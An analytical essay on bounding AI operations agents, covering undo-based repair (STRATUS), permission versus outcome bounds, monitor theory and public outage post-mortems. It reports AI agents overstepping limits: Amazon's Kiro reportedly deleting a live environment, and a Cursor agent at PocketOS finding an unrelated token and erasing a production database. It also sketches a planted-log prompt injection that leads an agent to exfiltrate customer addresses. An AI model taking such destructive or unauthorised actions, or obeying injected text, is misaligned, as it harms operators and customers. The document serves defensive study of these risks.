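STRATUS records each change its repair agent makes and the state that existed before it. It undoes a transaction by reversing these changes, starting with the latest. This suits Kubernetes well, because restoring an old desired state causes the control plane to bring the old programs back. Undoing a transaction does not restore customers' data or recall messages already sent, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect undo for every possible change remains difficult.

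*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring a state exactly. Someone must have recorded the whole earlier state, the agent must have the authority to write it back, and nobody outside the system can have seen the changed state or acted on it. If the shop's agent sets the wrong number of replicas, it can meet all three conditions by quickly setting the number back. If it publishes a wrong price and customers place orders, it fails the third condition.

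Restoring a recorded state can itself do damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file, another writer made later changes, and the researchers then restored the original. The file matched its earlier state, but the later work was gone. Merging the versions instead kept the later work when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When the edits overlapped, the software left the conflict unresolved.

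The shop would have the same problem with its orders. Restoring the database to its state ten minutes ago would also delete every order placed since then. STRATUS's rule of one writer at a time does not prevent this, because it applies to agents, not customers.

Undoing a task is harder when it involves several systems. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) notes that a single agent may edit files, a database and settings and also call an outside web service, and each has its own way of undoing changes, if it has one. The paper proposes labeling every change with the task that caused it, so that software can reverse one agent's work without affecting another's. *Planarian* (2026) describes a related approach that takes simultaneous snapshots of an agent's local files and the remote systems it has changed.

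### The outcome bound rests on permission bounds

STRATUS enforces its assumptions mainly by restricting what its agents can do. The detection and diagnosis agents can only read. The repair and undo agents can make changes, but never at the same time. STRATUS allows an action only if it has a way to reverse it. It rejects some destructive commands and turns others into reversible ones, for example by moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it. It also blocks interactive sessions and namespace deletion. Commands that chain several operations are blocked too, because checking every possible combination would be impractical.

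All of these are permission bounds, and the proof fails without them. If the repair agent had a credential to delete a disk directly, the undo agent could not restore the data, and severity could stay above its starting value. Chen and colleagues concede that their list of forbidden commands may miss some destructive ones. Statesman and ARBITER also depend on permissions, because in both systems the program that proposes a change cannot make it directly.

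The permissions that support an outcome bound can be much broader than those for a single task. To write them, the operator has to work out which actions software can reverse and which would bypass the checks. The operator can do this before knowing what the next fault will be, whereas least privilege requires predicting what the repair will need.

### Does undoing failed repairs help?

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a collection of faults in simulated cloud services. They also ran it without some of its parts:

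| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 812 seconds |
| One attempt, no retry | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 73 seconds |
| Retries, but no undo | 3 of 13 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds |

Retrying helped very little unless STRATUS first undid the failed attempt. The percentages are rough because there were so few problems, but the gap between nine and three is large. The tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Current models are much more capable and probably need fewer attempts, so undoing failed repairs may now add less to the success rate.

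On ITBench, a similar collection with 18 repair problems, STRATUS solved nine problems both with and without the undo. The researchers attribute the equal results to eight problems in which restarting the affected pods made the fault disappear, because the software that injected the fault did not recognize the new pods. In a real system, a wrong setting or a broken disk would remain after a restart. These eight problems are therefore a poor test of STRATUS's ability to make real repairs, and STRATUS had little need for the undo in them.

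Clark and colleagues, who include several of STRATUS's developers, later tested STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the 90 problems in SREGym. It repaired 78.5% of the faults, the highest rate of any agent they tested, which they attribute to the undo. But Claude Code, a general coding agent using the same model, repaired 75.6%. The two agents differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the undo.

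When Clark and colleagues added brief, unrelated disturbances, such as pods that crashed and recovered, STRATUS fell to 61.1% while Claude Code scored 76.3%. They found that the disturbances misled all the agents about the cause of a fault. STRATUS may have another weakness, because a passing disturbance can change its severity score and make a good repair look harmful, but they did not test this.

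### Adding up faults can hide a worse one

A single severity score lets an agent trade one problem for another. Suppose a repair at the shop clears three alerts but stops both standby copies of the order database, which sets off two new alerts. If only the alerts change, the score falls and STRATUS keeps the repair. The shop would then have no standby to take over if the primary database failed.

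Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SiLR*, studied this weakness in a simulated power grid. A language model had to relieve overloaded power lines, which took several actions. Software tried each proposed action on a copy of the simulator and then decided whether to allow it. The researchers compared three rules on 21 runs:

| The software allows an action if | Runs that ended with no overload |
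|---|---|
| No line is overloaded afterwards | 0 of 21 |
| The total overload does not rise, apart from a small margin | 9 of 21, with the best margin |
| No new line is overloaded, and no existing overload grows by more than about 5% | 21 of 21 |

The strictest rule failed completely because the first step of a long repair always leaves some lines overloaded. The rule based on a total would allow an action that changes the overloads on two lines from 10 each to 19 and 0.1, because the total falls from 20 to 19.1, even though the overload on one line almost doubles.

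Rules based on a total do not always fail this badly. The 21 runs came from three chosen scenarios. Over the full set of 24 scenarios, the rule based on a total succeeded in 96 of 120 runs and the line-by-line rule in all 120. But the line-by-line rule allows a 5% margin at every step, so one overload could grow by nearly half over the eight steps of a run. Its guarantee also holds only if the real system behaves like the simulator. In these tests the two matched exactly, because the "real" grid was also a simulation.

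Incidents usually begin with at least one invariant already broken, so the software should judge each invariant separately. It should also allow a repair that improves a broken invariant, even if the repair doesn't fix it in one step.

### One change at the shop

Suppose yesterday's release has slowed the shop's checkouts, and 3% of requests now time out. It is the busiest hour, with 800 requests a second, and all 12 replicas are running. The agent proposes to roll back to the previous release by replacing three replicas at a time.

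The software predicts the plan's effect on capacity. With three replicas out of service, the other nine can handle 900 requests a second, but the capacity invariant requires 1,000, so the software refuses the plan and gives the reason. The agent then proposes to replace two at a time, which leaves capacity for exactly 1,000, and the plan passes. The model also predicts that the database will not change. That is correct only if yesterday's release did not change how the database stores orders, so the model needs to include whether it did.

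By the time the first command is ready to run, the load has risen to 840 requests a second. The invariant now requires capacity for 1,050, or 11 replicas, so the software lets the agent replace only one replica at a time. It also confirms that the primary and at least one copy of the database are running and that the latest backup is nine hours old. Because the backup's age does not prove that the operator can restore it, the software also needs the result of a recent trial restore.

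The error rate is already above its 1% limit, and replacing one replica should reduce it only to about 2.75%. A rule requiring an error rate below 1% after every step would therefore block the repair. Until the error rate is back under the limit, the software instead requires that it not get worse.

After each replacement, the software measures the error rate again. If the rate keeps falling and ends at 0.2%, the previous release stays. If the previous release cannot read orders that the new one saved, and errors climb to 5% after four replacements, the software puts the new release back on those four replicas and the error rate returns to 3%. It must not also restore the database, because that would erase orders customers placed during the repair.

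## Can a permission bound guarantee an outcome?

The checks in the shop's rollback depend on fresh measurements and a model of what each change does. The operator would need neither if the agent's permissions ruled out every bad result in advance. Permissions can sometimes do this, but a sensible list of allowed commands is not enough.

### The condition for a guarantee

Call a state acceptable if it satisfies the outcome bound. A permission bound guarantees the outcome bound when all of the following are true:

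1. The system starts in an acceptable state.
2. From any acceptable state, every action the agent may take leads to an acceptable state.
3. From any acceptable state, every change in the surroundings, such as a rise in load or a broken machine, also leads to an acceptable state.

The proof is by induction, like the one for STRATUS. Since no single step can take the system out of the acceptable states, no sequence of steps can.

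A minimum number of replicas can meet this condition. With a minimum of m replicas, the shop's checkout can always handle at least 100m requests a second, so the capacity invariant holds at a load of L whenever

100m ≥ 1.25 × L, or equivalently L ≤ 80m.

A minimum of three replicas is enough for loads up to 240, and a minimum of 10 is enough for loads up to 800. If the load never exceeds 800 and replicas never fail, an agent that must keep at least 10 running cannot break the capacity rule even if it tries. But with this higher minimum, the shop gives up the night-time saving.

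A permission that is harmless in practice can also fail the condition. Suppose the agent may restart copy B of the order database but not copy A, and the rule is that at least one copy must be running. Restarting B while A was down would break the rule, so the permission fails the second requirement. But if nothing ever stops A, B can be restarted safely. The operator can show this by using a stricter rule, "copy A is running". Restarting B cannot break the stricter rule, and the original rule follows from it.

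### Where the guarantee fails at the shop

Suppose the operator replaces the fixed minimum with a rule that lets the agent remove at most two replicas at a time. At a load of 800 requests a second, going from 12 replicas to 10 is safe. But the agent can repeat the command, going to 8 and then 6, which leaves capacity for only 600. An operator who tested the command once, at 12 replicas, would find no problem. The problem starts at 10 replicas, which is still acceptable but has no capacity to spare.

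The guarantee can also fail when the agent does nothing. If a sale raises the load to 1,100, the invariant requires capacity for 1,375, and 12 replicas provide only 1,200. No limit on the agent's actions could prevent this, and a narrow limit could prolong it, because an agent that may only remove replicas cannot add the two the shop now needs.

The operator can restore the guarantee by keeping a margin. If the load might jump from 800 to 1,100 before anyone can react, the shop needs 14 replicas instead of 10 at a load of 800. But a margin does not help with every change in the surroundings. If the nightly job has failed, a backup that is 23 hours old will break the 24-hour rule within an hour.

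Other programs can also act on the agent's behalf. Suppose the agent is allowed to edit only one file, which lists everything that should be running in the cluster. A deployment program with administrator's rights reads the file every few minutes and changes the cluster to match. If the agent removes the lines that describe the invoice archive, the deployment program deletes the archive, even though none of the agent's own commands broke the rule "delete nothing".

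### Permission and authority

An agent's authority is everything it can cause to happen. The deployment program extends this agent's authority beyond its permissions. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* (2003) illustrates the difference with Alice, who has permission to read a password file, and Bob, who does not. If Alice may talk to Bob and sends him copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file. That authority depends partly on Alice's permissions and behavior, so looking up Bob's permissions would not reveal it.

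Miller and Shapiro also compare two ways of copying a file on Unix. The command "cp foo.txt bar.txt" gives the copying program two file names. The program has to open the files itself, so it needs access to any file the user might name. With "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the user's command shell opens the two files and passes them to the program already open. The result is the same, but the program needs access only to those two files. Miller and Shapiro argue that least privilege could mean either least permission or least authority, and that the difference is enormous.

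The shop's deployment program is like "cp", because it has administrator's rights to everything and a file determines which of them it uses. An operator who looks only at permissions has to assume that the program might do anything it is able to do. The operator can then reliably rule out a harm if no path connects the agent to it, but otherwise can conclude only that the harm might be possible. Knowing how the program behaves allows a more precise answer. For example, if the program takes only the checkout's release number from the file, the agent can choose a release by editing the file but cannot delete the archive that way.

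Under the guarantee condition, an action's effect must include whatever other programs do in response to it. Tracing those responses can take much more work than reading a list of permissions.

### Can an agent's permissions spread?

Permissions can change. An agent that is allowed to create accounts or assign roles might, after several steps, obtain a permission that nobody meant it to have.

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents permissions as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might access. Each cell lists rights, such as "read" or "own". A command checks that certain rights are present and then changes the table by adding or removing a right, or by creating or destroying a row or column. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands can put a given right into a cell that lacked it. Harrison, Ruzzo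 and Ullman asked whether a computer can work out the answer in advance.

They proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every such system. Their proof uses the Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. In their permission table, a chain of users represents the tape and the users' rights represent the symbols. The table's commands imitate the machine's moves, so a particular right appears only if the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm for the safety question could therefore predict whether any given Turing machine will reach its final state, which mathematicians had already proved no algorithm can do.

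The result covers all possible systems together, and many restricted systems are easier. If every command makes only one change to the table, an algorithm can always find the answer. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li (2006) found that part of the original proof for these systems wrongly ignored commands that remove rights. They corrected the proof, and the result stands. If commands cannot create new users or objects, an algorithm can also find the answer, but it may be too slow to use. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Foundational Results* describes a system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented, also in 1976, for which the time needed to find the answer grows only in proportion to the system's size.

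Sometimes a person can settle the question by inspection. In an example from Tripunitara and Li, Alice owns a file, and the only command that grants the right to read it requires the granter to have that right already. Since nobody has the right at the start, nobody can ever get it.

Harrison and colleagues warned against making too much of their result. In their view, it means only that designers must study restricted or individual cases. They also advised leaving trusted people out of the table when asking whether permissions can spread. The shop's operator can grant any permission to anyone, so permissions can always spread if the analysis includes the operator.

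An operator can avoid most of the difficulty by barring the agent from granting permissions, creating accounts or changing roles. The shop's policy already denies all three by default. These restrictions keep the agent's permissions fixed, but its authority can still exceed them, as in the deployment program example.

### Agents that approve each other's actions

Authority is harder to trace when several agents work together, because one may approve another's request or supply the information behind it. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a method for finding dangerous combinations before the agents start work.

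The method maps the agents and draws an arrow from one to another if their connection scores above a threshold and either the first can write something the second reads or the two can exchange messages. An agent's effective autonomy is its own permitted actions plus those of every agent it can reach by following the arrows.

The score is higher when the agents' resources are far apart in the company or especially sensitive:

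score = 2^−(2D + 1) × sensitivity

D is the number of levels between the top of the company's structure and the smallest unit that contains both resources. Sensitivity ranges from 1 to 2. At a sensitivity of 1.75, two resources in different top-level divisions (D = 0) score 0.875, and two in different departments of the same division (D = 1) score about 0.22. The connection's score is the highest among the relevant pairs of resources.

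A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three requirements. First, no two actions within an agent's effective autonomy may score above a set budget. Second, the company must have authorized every arrow. Third, no two agents may be able to defeat a control together, for instance because one can influence the agent whose approval it needs.

In Parisel's worked example, one agent requests a release and writes supporting evidence, which a second agent reads before deciding. The agents each score about 0.22, below the budget of 0.5, so both would pass if reviewed separately. The method still reports a problem because the requesting agent can influence the decision.

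The shop would have the same problem if a second agent approved the repair agent's deletions based on the repair agent's own explanations, because a mistaken explanation could lead to a mistaken approval. The method could miss this if the operator set the threshold too high. Two agents that work on the same cluster are close together in the company, and in the worked example a connection within one small finance unit scores only 0.014, which is too low for an arrow.

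Parisel demonstrates the method only on an invented company. The method ignores time and the order of actions, and it assigns a distance of zero between reading a resource and deleting it. Its sensitivity labels cover the secrecy and correctness of data but not whether a service stays available. The method could help the shop's operator notice a weak approval process, but it could not guarantee that the capacity rule would be followed.

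### How permissions turn into outcome checks

A permission can depend on more than the name of a command. As the operator adds conditions, the rule gradually becomes a test of the outcome:

| What the agent may do | What the software needs to know |
|---|---|
| Scale the checkout | Who is calling, and the command |
| Set the number of replicas to between 10 and 20 | The number requested |
| Remove up to two replicas a day | What the agent has already done today |
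| Remove a replica if the others can handle 1.25 times the load | The load and the number of working replicas |
| Make any change that leaves capacity for 1.25 times the load | The load, and the effect of any possible change |

The rule about handling 1.25 times the load is written as a permission, but it blocks the same replica cuts as the capacity invariant. It differs from a full outcome bound only in that it applies to one command, so the agent could still reduce capacity in another way, such as giving each replica less processor time. A full outcome bound covers every method, but the software then has to predict what each one would do.

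An outcome bound can sometimes replace a permission bound too. The invariant "every invoice in the archive remains readable" rules out deleting invoices, as "do not delete invoices" does, and it also rules out overwriting them. This works because a missing or damaged invoice is visible in the state of the archive.

Copying data does not change the shop's operating state, so it breaks no rule about that state. Suppose an attacker plants an instruction in a log, and the agent responds by sending customers' addresses to an outside server. All four invariants still hold: the checkout has the same capacity, the backup is just as recent, the databases are running and the error rate has not changed. To prevent the copying, the operator has to limit what the agent can read or where it can send data.

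### What a monitor can enforce by stopping an agent

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it checks each step as a program is about to take it, and stops the program when the step would break the rule. The monitor can track the program's actions, the system's states or both, so the results apply to permission bounds and outcome bounds alike. A monitor of this kind can enforce a rule only if:

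- It can judge each run of the program separately, without knowing what would happen in other runs.
- A later step can never make up for a violation, since the program might stop before taking that step.
- Every violation becomes apparent after a finite number of steps.

Rules with these features are called safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. "The agent never deletes anything" is a safety property because the monitor can detect a delete command and stop the agent before the command runs.

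Some repairs need a rule that requires the agent to act. Suppose the agent has to shut down the primary database and then promote a copy to replace it. A monitor can block every other command between those two steps, but it cannot make the agent take the second one. Stopping the agent between them could leave the shop with no primary database. Schneider gives a similar example from commerce, in which a monitor can prevent a seller who has been paid from doing anything except deliver the goods, but the seller can still do nothing.

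A system that can undo changes is more powerful than one that can only block them, because it can also act. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) cites work by Ligatti and others on monitors that can insert their own actions and suppress a program's actions without ending the program. Such monitors can enforce some rules that a monitor limited to stopping the program cannot.

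Deadlines cause a separate difficulty because, as Schneider observed, a monitor that stops the program does not stop the clock. "No customer waits more than ten seconds" has all three of the features above, since a violation can be detected as soon as the ten seconds have passed, but stopping the program does not prevent it. Basin and colleagues account for this in the theory by separating the events a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as clock ticks and failures. In their examples, a monitor can enforce a ban on logins for three units of time after a failure, because it can block the logins, but it cannot enforce delivery within three units of a request, because the event that breaks the rule is a clock tick.

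Software can enforce "the agent never reduces capacity below 1.25 times the load" by refusing the agent's commands. Refusing commands is not enough to enforce "capacity is always at least 1.25 times the load", because it cannot prevent a rise in the shop's load, just as it cannot prevent a clock tick. Something must also add replicas quickly enough when the load rises.

A monitor that must judge each run separately cannot enforce a ban on information leaks. Whether a message reveals something about a customer depends on whether it would have been different if the customer's data had been different, which a monitor cannot determine from a single run. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. This prevents the leak but also blocks harmless messages, such as a report telling the operator what caused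 the fault. It also works only if the rule's author has identified every way the program could send a message.

### Certified procedures

In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson proposed a way to make permissions guarantee an outcome. Their paper, *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, argued that military security dealt mainly with keeping data secret, while businesses also needed to keep it correct. In their design, users can change important data only by running procedures that someone has certified to keep valid data valid.

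Katzke and Ruthberg's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (1989) summarizes the design in nine rules. Four concern enforcement, which the computer carries out:

- Users change protected data only through the procedures.
- Each user runs only the procedures that the company has authorized for that user.
- Users must prove their identity.
- Only a security officer may change the authorizations.

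The other five concern certification. Someone must confirm that the data are valid and match the real world, and that each procedure takes the data from one valid state to another. The procedures must check any untrusted input or reject it, and the system must log every operation. The company must divide sensitive jobs among several people. In purchasing, for example, one person requests the goods, another orders them, a third receives them and a fourth authorizes payment.

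Double-entry bookkeeping shows how the guarantee works. Every transaction changes two accounts by matching amounts. If the books balance at the start and each procedure makes both entries or neither, they stay balanced. The rule about the security officer also prevents users from giving themselves new permissions.

The shop's operator could write two procedures for the agent. One would read the load, work out the smallest safe number of replicas, and then resize the checkout. The other would return the checkout to its previous release, replacing only as many replicas at a time as the load allowed, and would refuse if the new release had changed how the database stores orders. The agent's credential would let it run these procedures but not the commands inside them. The agent must also be unable to edit the procedures, just as Katzke and Ruthberg's report describes barring programmers from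 using their own applications in live operation.

A cluster is harder to protect this way than a set of accounts, because accounts change only when someone runs a procedure, while load and hardware can change without one. The procedures could guarantee that the agent never cuts capacity too far, but they couldn't guarantee that the shop always has enough.

Certification is also generally much harder than enforcement, according to the workshop's summary. To certify the release procedure, someone has to show that it preserves every invariant from any acceptable state, including when a replica has just failed or another repair is under way. The operator can do this in advance for resizing and releases. But neither procedure can repair a damaged database index, so if that is why the checkouts are slow, the agent has to hand the problem to the operator.

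## Which real outages would each kind of bound have stopped?

Most of the failures discussed so far come from constructed examples or laboratory tests. Real outages are a harder test because the companies involved already had their own permissions and checks. Public accounts of five outages between 2017 and 2026 are detailed enough to ask whether the person or program that took the harmful action had permission to take it. They also help show which narrower permission or invariant would have stopped the action, and whether the operator could reasonably have written it beforehand.

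AI agents were involved in only two of the five outages. The other three involved engineers and ordinary automation, and they are useful because the operators published the causes.

### Amazon S3, February 2017

Amazon S3 stores files for other companies' websites and programs. As AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* explains, S3's billing system was running slowly on the morning of 28 February 2017. An engineer followed an established procedure to remove a small number of servers, but one of the command's inputs was wrong, and the command removed a larger set. Those servers supported two other parts of S3, one that records where every file is and one that allocates space for new files. Both needed a full restart, which AWS had not done in its larger regions for many years. S3 took more than four hours to recover fully.

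The engineer had permission to run the command and needed it, since AWS routinely removes and replaces servers. A narrower permission could have limited each command to perhaps a few servers, or to the part of S3 that the billing system uses. An invariant could have required every part of S3 to keep the minimum capacity it needs.

AWS changed its tool to remove servers more slowly and to block any removal that would take a part of S3 below its minimum capacity. The second change is a capacity invariant like the online shop's.

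AWS could have written the rule earlier, because a minimum capacity blocks any removal that would go below it, whatever caused the mistake. Its engineers may have seen little need for one, since they had designed S3 so that losing a lot of capacity would have little or no effect on customers.

### Facebook, October 2021

Facebook's datacenters exchange data over the company's own worldwide network, called the backbone. According to Facebook (2021), during routine maintenance on 4 October 2021, a command meant to assess the backbone's available capacity disconnected every datacenter. Facebook had a tool that audits such commands, but a bug in the tool caused it to fail to block this one.

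A safety rule in Facebook's DNS servers then made the outage worse. DNS translates a website's name into the numerical address that computers use. Facebook's DNS servers stop announcing themselves to the internet when they lose contact with the datacenters, because this usually means their own connection is faulty. This time they all lost contact at once, so they all stopped announcing themselves, and nobody could look up Facebook's address. The outage lasted about six hours, according to Richard (2022) in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*.

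If the command only needed to measure capacity, a read-only credential would have prevented the damage. But Richard, who worked at Facebook's parent company Meta, attributes the outage to configuration changes made by maintenance commands, so the command may have needed permission to change the routers. A credential that reached only one section of the backbone at a time would have been safer.

The obvious invariant is that every datacenter keeps a path to the others. Microsoft's Statesman enforced a similar rule between racks of servers years earlier. Facebook had also foreseen this general kind of mistake, since it had built the audit tool. The company has not explained whether the tool examined the command itself or predicted the resulting state, so we can't tell which kind of bound failed. It declined to give more detail for *What Caused the Facebook Outage?*, an article in Communications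 of the ACM. Two security experts quoted in the article criticized the network's dependence on one check. A credential limited to one section of the network would have contained the damage even with the bug in the audit tool.

A rollback would have been difficult. Facebook's engineers lost both their normal and backup network access, and the loss of DNS disabled many of their repair tools. They had to go to the datacenters in person, where strict physical and system security slowed them down, a tradeoff Facebook still considered worthwhile. Software that tried to undo the change from a central computer would also have lost contact with the routers, so each router would have needed to restore its own earlier settings.

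### Amazon DynamoDB, October 2025

DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Its DNS record lists the addresses of its load balancers, which spread incoming requests across servers. To keep the record up to date, a program called the Planner writes plans for which load balancers should receive traffic. Three other programs, called Enactors, apply the plans independently, so that updates continue if one Enactor fails.

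AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how these programs emptied the record for Northern Virginia on the night of 19 October 2025:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor applied the newest one.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the newest plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then.
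4. The other Enactor ran its usual clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. This deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and left the record with no addresses.

The deletion also prevented every Enactor from applying further plans, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. New connections to DynamoDB failed for nearly three hours, and the wider disruption to AWS lasted over 14 hours.

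Each program had permission for everything it did. A shorter list of commands would not have helped, because the Enactors need those commands to replace DNS records and delete old plans. A ban on deleting any plan less than a day old might have worked, because it would have left an outdated list of addresses instead of an empty one. A ban on deleting the plan in use would also have worked, but enforcing it requires reading the live state, so it is an outcome check written as a permission.

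The invariant is simply that DynamoDB's record must never be empty. AWS could have written it without foreseeing this sequence of events. Its engineers had instead guarded against one possible cause, an old plan replacing a newer one, and their software checked for this only once, at the start. After the outage, AWS promised to fix the timing fault and add protections against incorrect plans.

A test after the change would have missed the problem if it only counted DNS errors. Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025* transcribes a talk in which Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, explained that looking up the empty record produced no addresses but also no error. Howard's team had designed the plans so that one change could restore an earlier plan, but the deletion left the automation unable to make that change.

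The shop's invariants have the same gap. If its DNS record became empty, new customers could not reach the checkout. Once the load fell to zero, the shop would sell nothing, but all four invariants would still hold. The checkout would have ample capacity, the backup and databases would be unaffected, and no requests would fail because none would arrive. To catch this, the operator needs a fifth invariant, such as "a test customer outside the cluster can open the checkout".

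AWS's Network Load Balancer also had trouble during the recovery. It tests its machines and stops sending traffic to those that seem unhealthy, but it began testing new machines before their network settings had arrived. Working machines failed the tests, and the automation took them out of use. AWS promised to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove in this way. It had said after the S3 outage in 2017 that it was auditing its other operational tools for similar safety checks, but Network Load Balancer still lacked this limit years later.

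### AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

AWS customers use Cost Explorer to see what they are spending. Rosner-Uddin (2026) reported in the Financial Times article *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* that Cost Explorer was interrupted for 13 hours in mid-December after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes. According to four people familiar with the matter, Kiro decided that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the machines, programs and settings that the service ran on.

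Amazon denies that this was an AI failure. It blames the interruption on user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and argues that the same thing could happen with any tool or by hand. It says the event was very limited and prompted no customer inquiries. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports that the interruption affected one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. AWS told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization by default, and that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected".

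The two accounts differ more over blame than over what happened. Amazon's statement neither confirms nor denies that Kiro chose to delete the environment, and an agent can make a bad choice while using a role that is too broad. The accounts conflict more clearly over a second outage. Rosner-Uddin's sources described an earlier AWS disruption that also involved an Amazon AI tool. Amazon denies that any second event affected AWS, and an AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in the company. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to blame the role, while the Financial Times relied on unnamed sources.

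Either account points to the same narrower permission, a separate role that could have let Kiro change Cost Explorer without letting it delete the live environment. Rosner-Uddin reports that Amazon's AI tools received the same permissions as the engineers using them. AWS's phrase "broader permissions than expected" suggests that someone foresaw the need for a narrower role but failed to set it up.

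To prevent the outage, an invariant would have had to apply throughout the job. A rule that compared only the start and the finish, as STRATUS does with its repairs, might have accepted the plan, since a recreated environment should work as well as the old one. A better rule would keep the old environment running until its replacement passed its tests. Engineers commonly replace live systems this way, so AWS could have written the rule beforehand. One senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

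Amazon added mandatory peer review for access to production systems, along with staff training. The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the requirement covers agents.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026 (the date in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*), an AI agent deleted PocketOS's live database with a single request.

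In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Crane recounts that the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When it met a credential that did not match, it tried to solve the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the company's cloud provider, Railway. It looked for a token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web addresses for its services. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the live database, which turned out to be on that volume, along with the backups stored there.

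PocketOS never intended the agent to do this, and its written instructions warned against destructive commands. But the token was valid, so Railway's API carried out the request.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane says Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so each one gave full control. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that customers could limit tokens to one workspace, project or environment. The token in this case had access to the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice clear. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the customer's AI had been "granted" a token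 with full permissions. Crane and Abdelwahab, however, both say the agent found the token.

A token limited to staging could not have deleted the live database. But PocketOS created the token involved to manage web addresses, probably including those of its live service. A token limited to the live environment might still have allowed the deletion, because Abdelwahab describes these limits as controlling where a token works, not which operations it can perform there. PocketOS needed a token that could only change web addresses. Railway offered more detailed permissions, but it designed them for outside apps acting on a user's behalf.

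The shop's backup rule would have stopped the deletion if Railway had applied it to the predicted result. Checking only for a recent backup beforehand would not have been enough, because any backups on the volume still existed until the agent deleted it. Software could have predicted the loss, since Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Only Railway could have enforced the rule, because the agent sent its request straight to Railway's API, bypassing any checks in PocketOS's own tools.

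Railway could have prepared for this. Its dashboard already delayed volume deletions by 48 hours so that users could change their minds, but its API deleted volumes immediately. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, another customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. PocketOS could also have kept a recent backup with another provider.

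More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. PocketOS had by then restored a three-month-old backup and was rebuilding newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Crane later confirmed that Railway had recovered the data. Leib reports that the recovery took 30 minutes once Cooper and Crane were in contact. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface.

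Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API and to the backups themselves. The delay makes a mistaken deletion reversible only when someone deletes the whole volume. In another support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data from inside a database asked for the same kind of recovery. Railway replied that the two situations were very different. An invariant about the data would cover both kinds of deletion, but the software enforcing it would need a description of what the customer's database should contain.

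### How far these judgments can be trusted

Anyone who knows how a system failed can write a rule that would have stopped the failure. The claim that a bound would have stopped an outage is therefore more reliable when the operator already had a similar rule beforehand. Railway had the delay in its dashboard, Facebook had the audit tool, and AWS apparently expected a narrower role for Cost Explorer. The evidence is weaker for a minimum-capacity rule in S3 and a nonempty-record rule in DynamoDB, because AWS announced its new protections only after those outages.

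An AI agent's response to a refusal is also harder to predict than a person's. At S3, an engineer whose command failed would probably have noticed the wrong number and corrected it, but an agent might have looked for another way to proceed. The PocketOS agent searched for a token to carry out its plan, and Yang and colleagues found that errors can lead models to choose more powerful tools. A narrower token would have stopped its deletion request, but the agent might then have found another. A check inside Railway would have been more reliable, provided every method of deletion went through it.

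The agent told Crane it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence about the cause, because explanations that language models write after the event may not reflect what led to the action.

These comparisons also leave out the work that a new rule would block. If AWS had set S3's minimum capacity too high, its engineers could not have replaced servers normally. None of the companies published how often its new rules stop harmless changes.

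Published incidents are not a representative sample. AWS promises a public summary only when an incident has a broad and significant effect on customers, and its page lists 18 since 2011. The Cost Explorer outage is not among them, and the public learned of it from journalists. Other failures become known because the person affected describes them. Fortune (2026), for example, reports on Alexey Grigorev, an engineer whose Claude Code agent erased a live website and its database after a setup mistake on a new laptop.

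Companies and journalists also disagree about which incidents count as AI failures. In a later dispute with the Financial Times about outages on its shopping site, Amazon acknowledged that one incident involved an AI tool. An engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. Bounds on the tool's actions would not have prevented this incident, because it was the engineer who acted on the advice.

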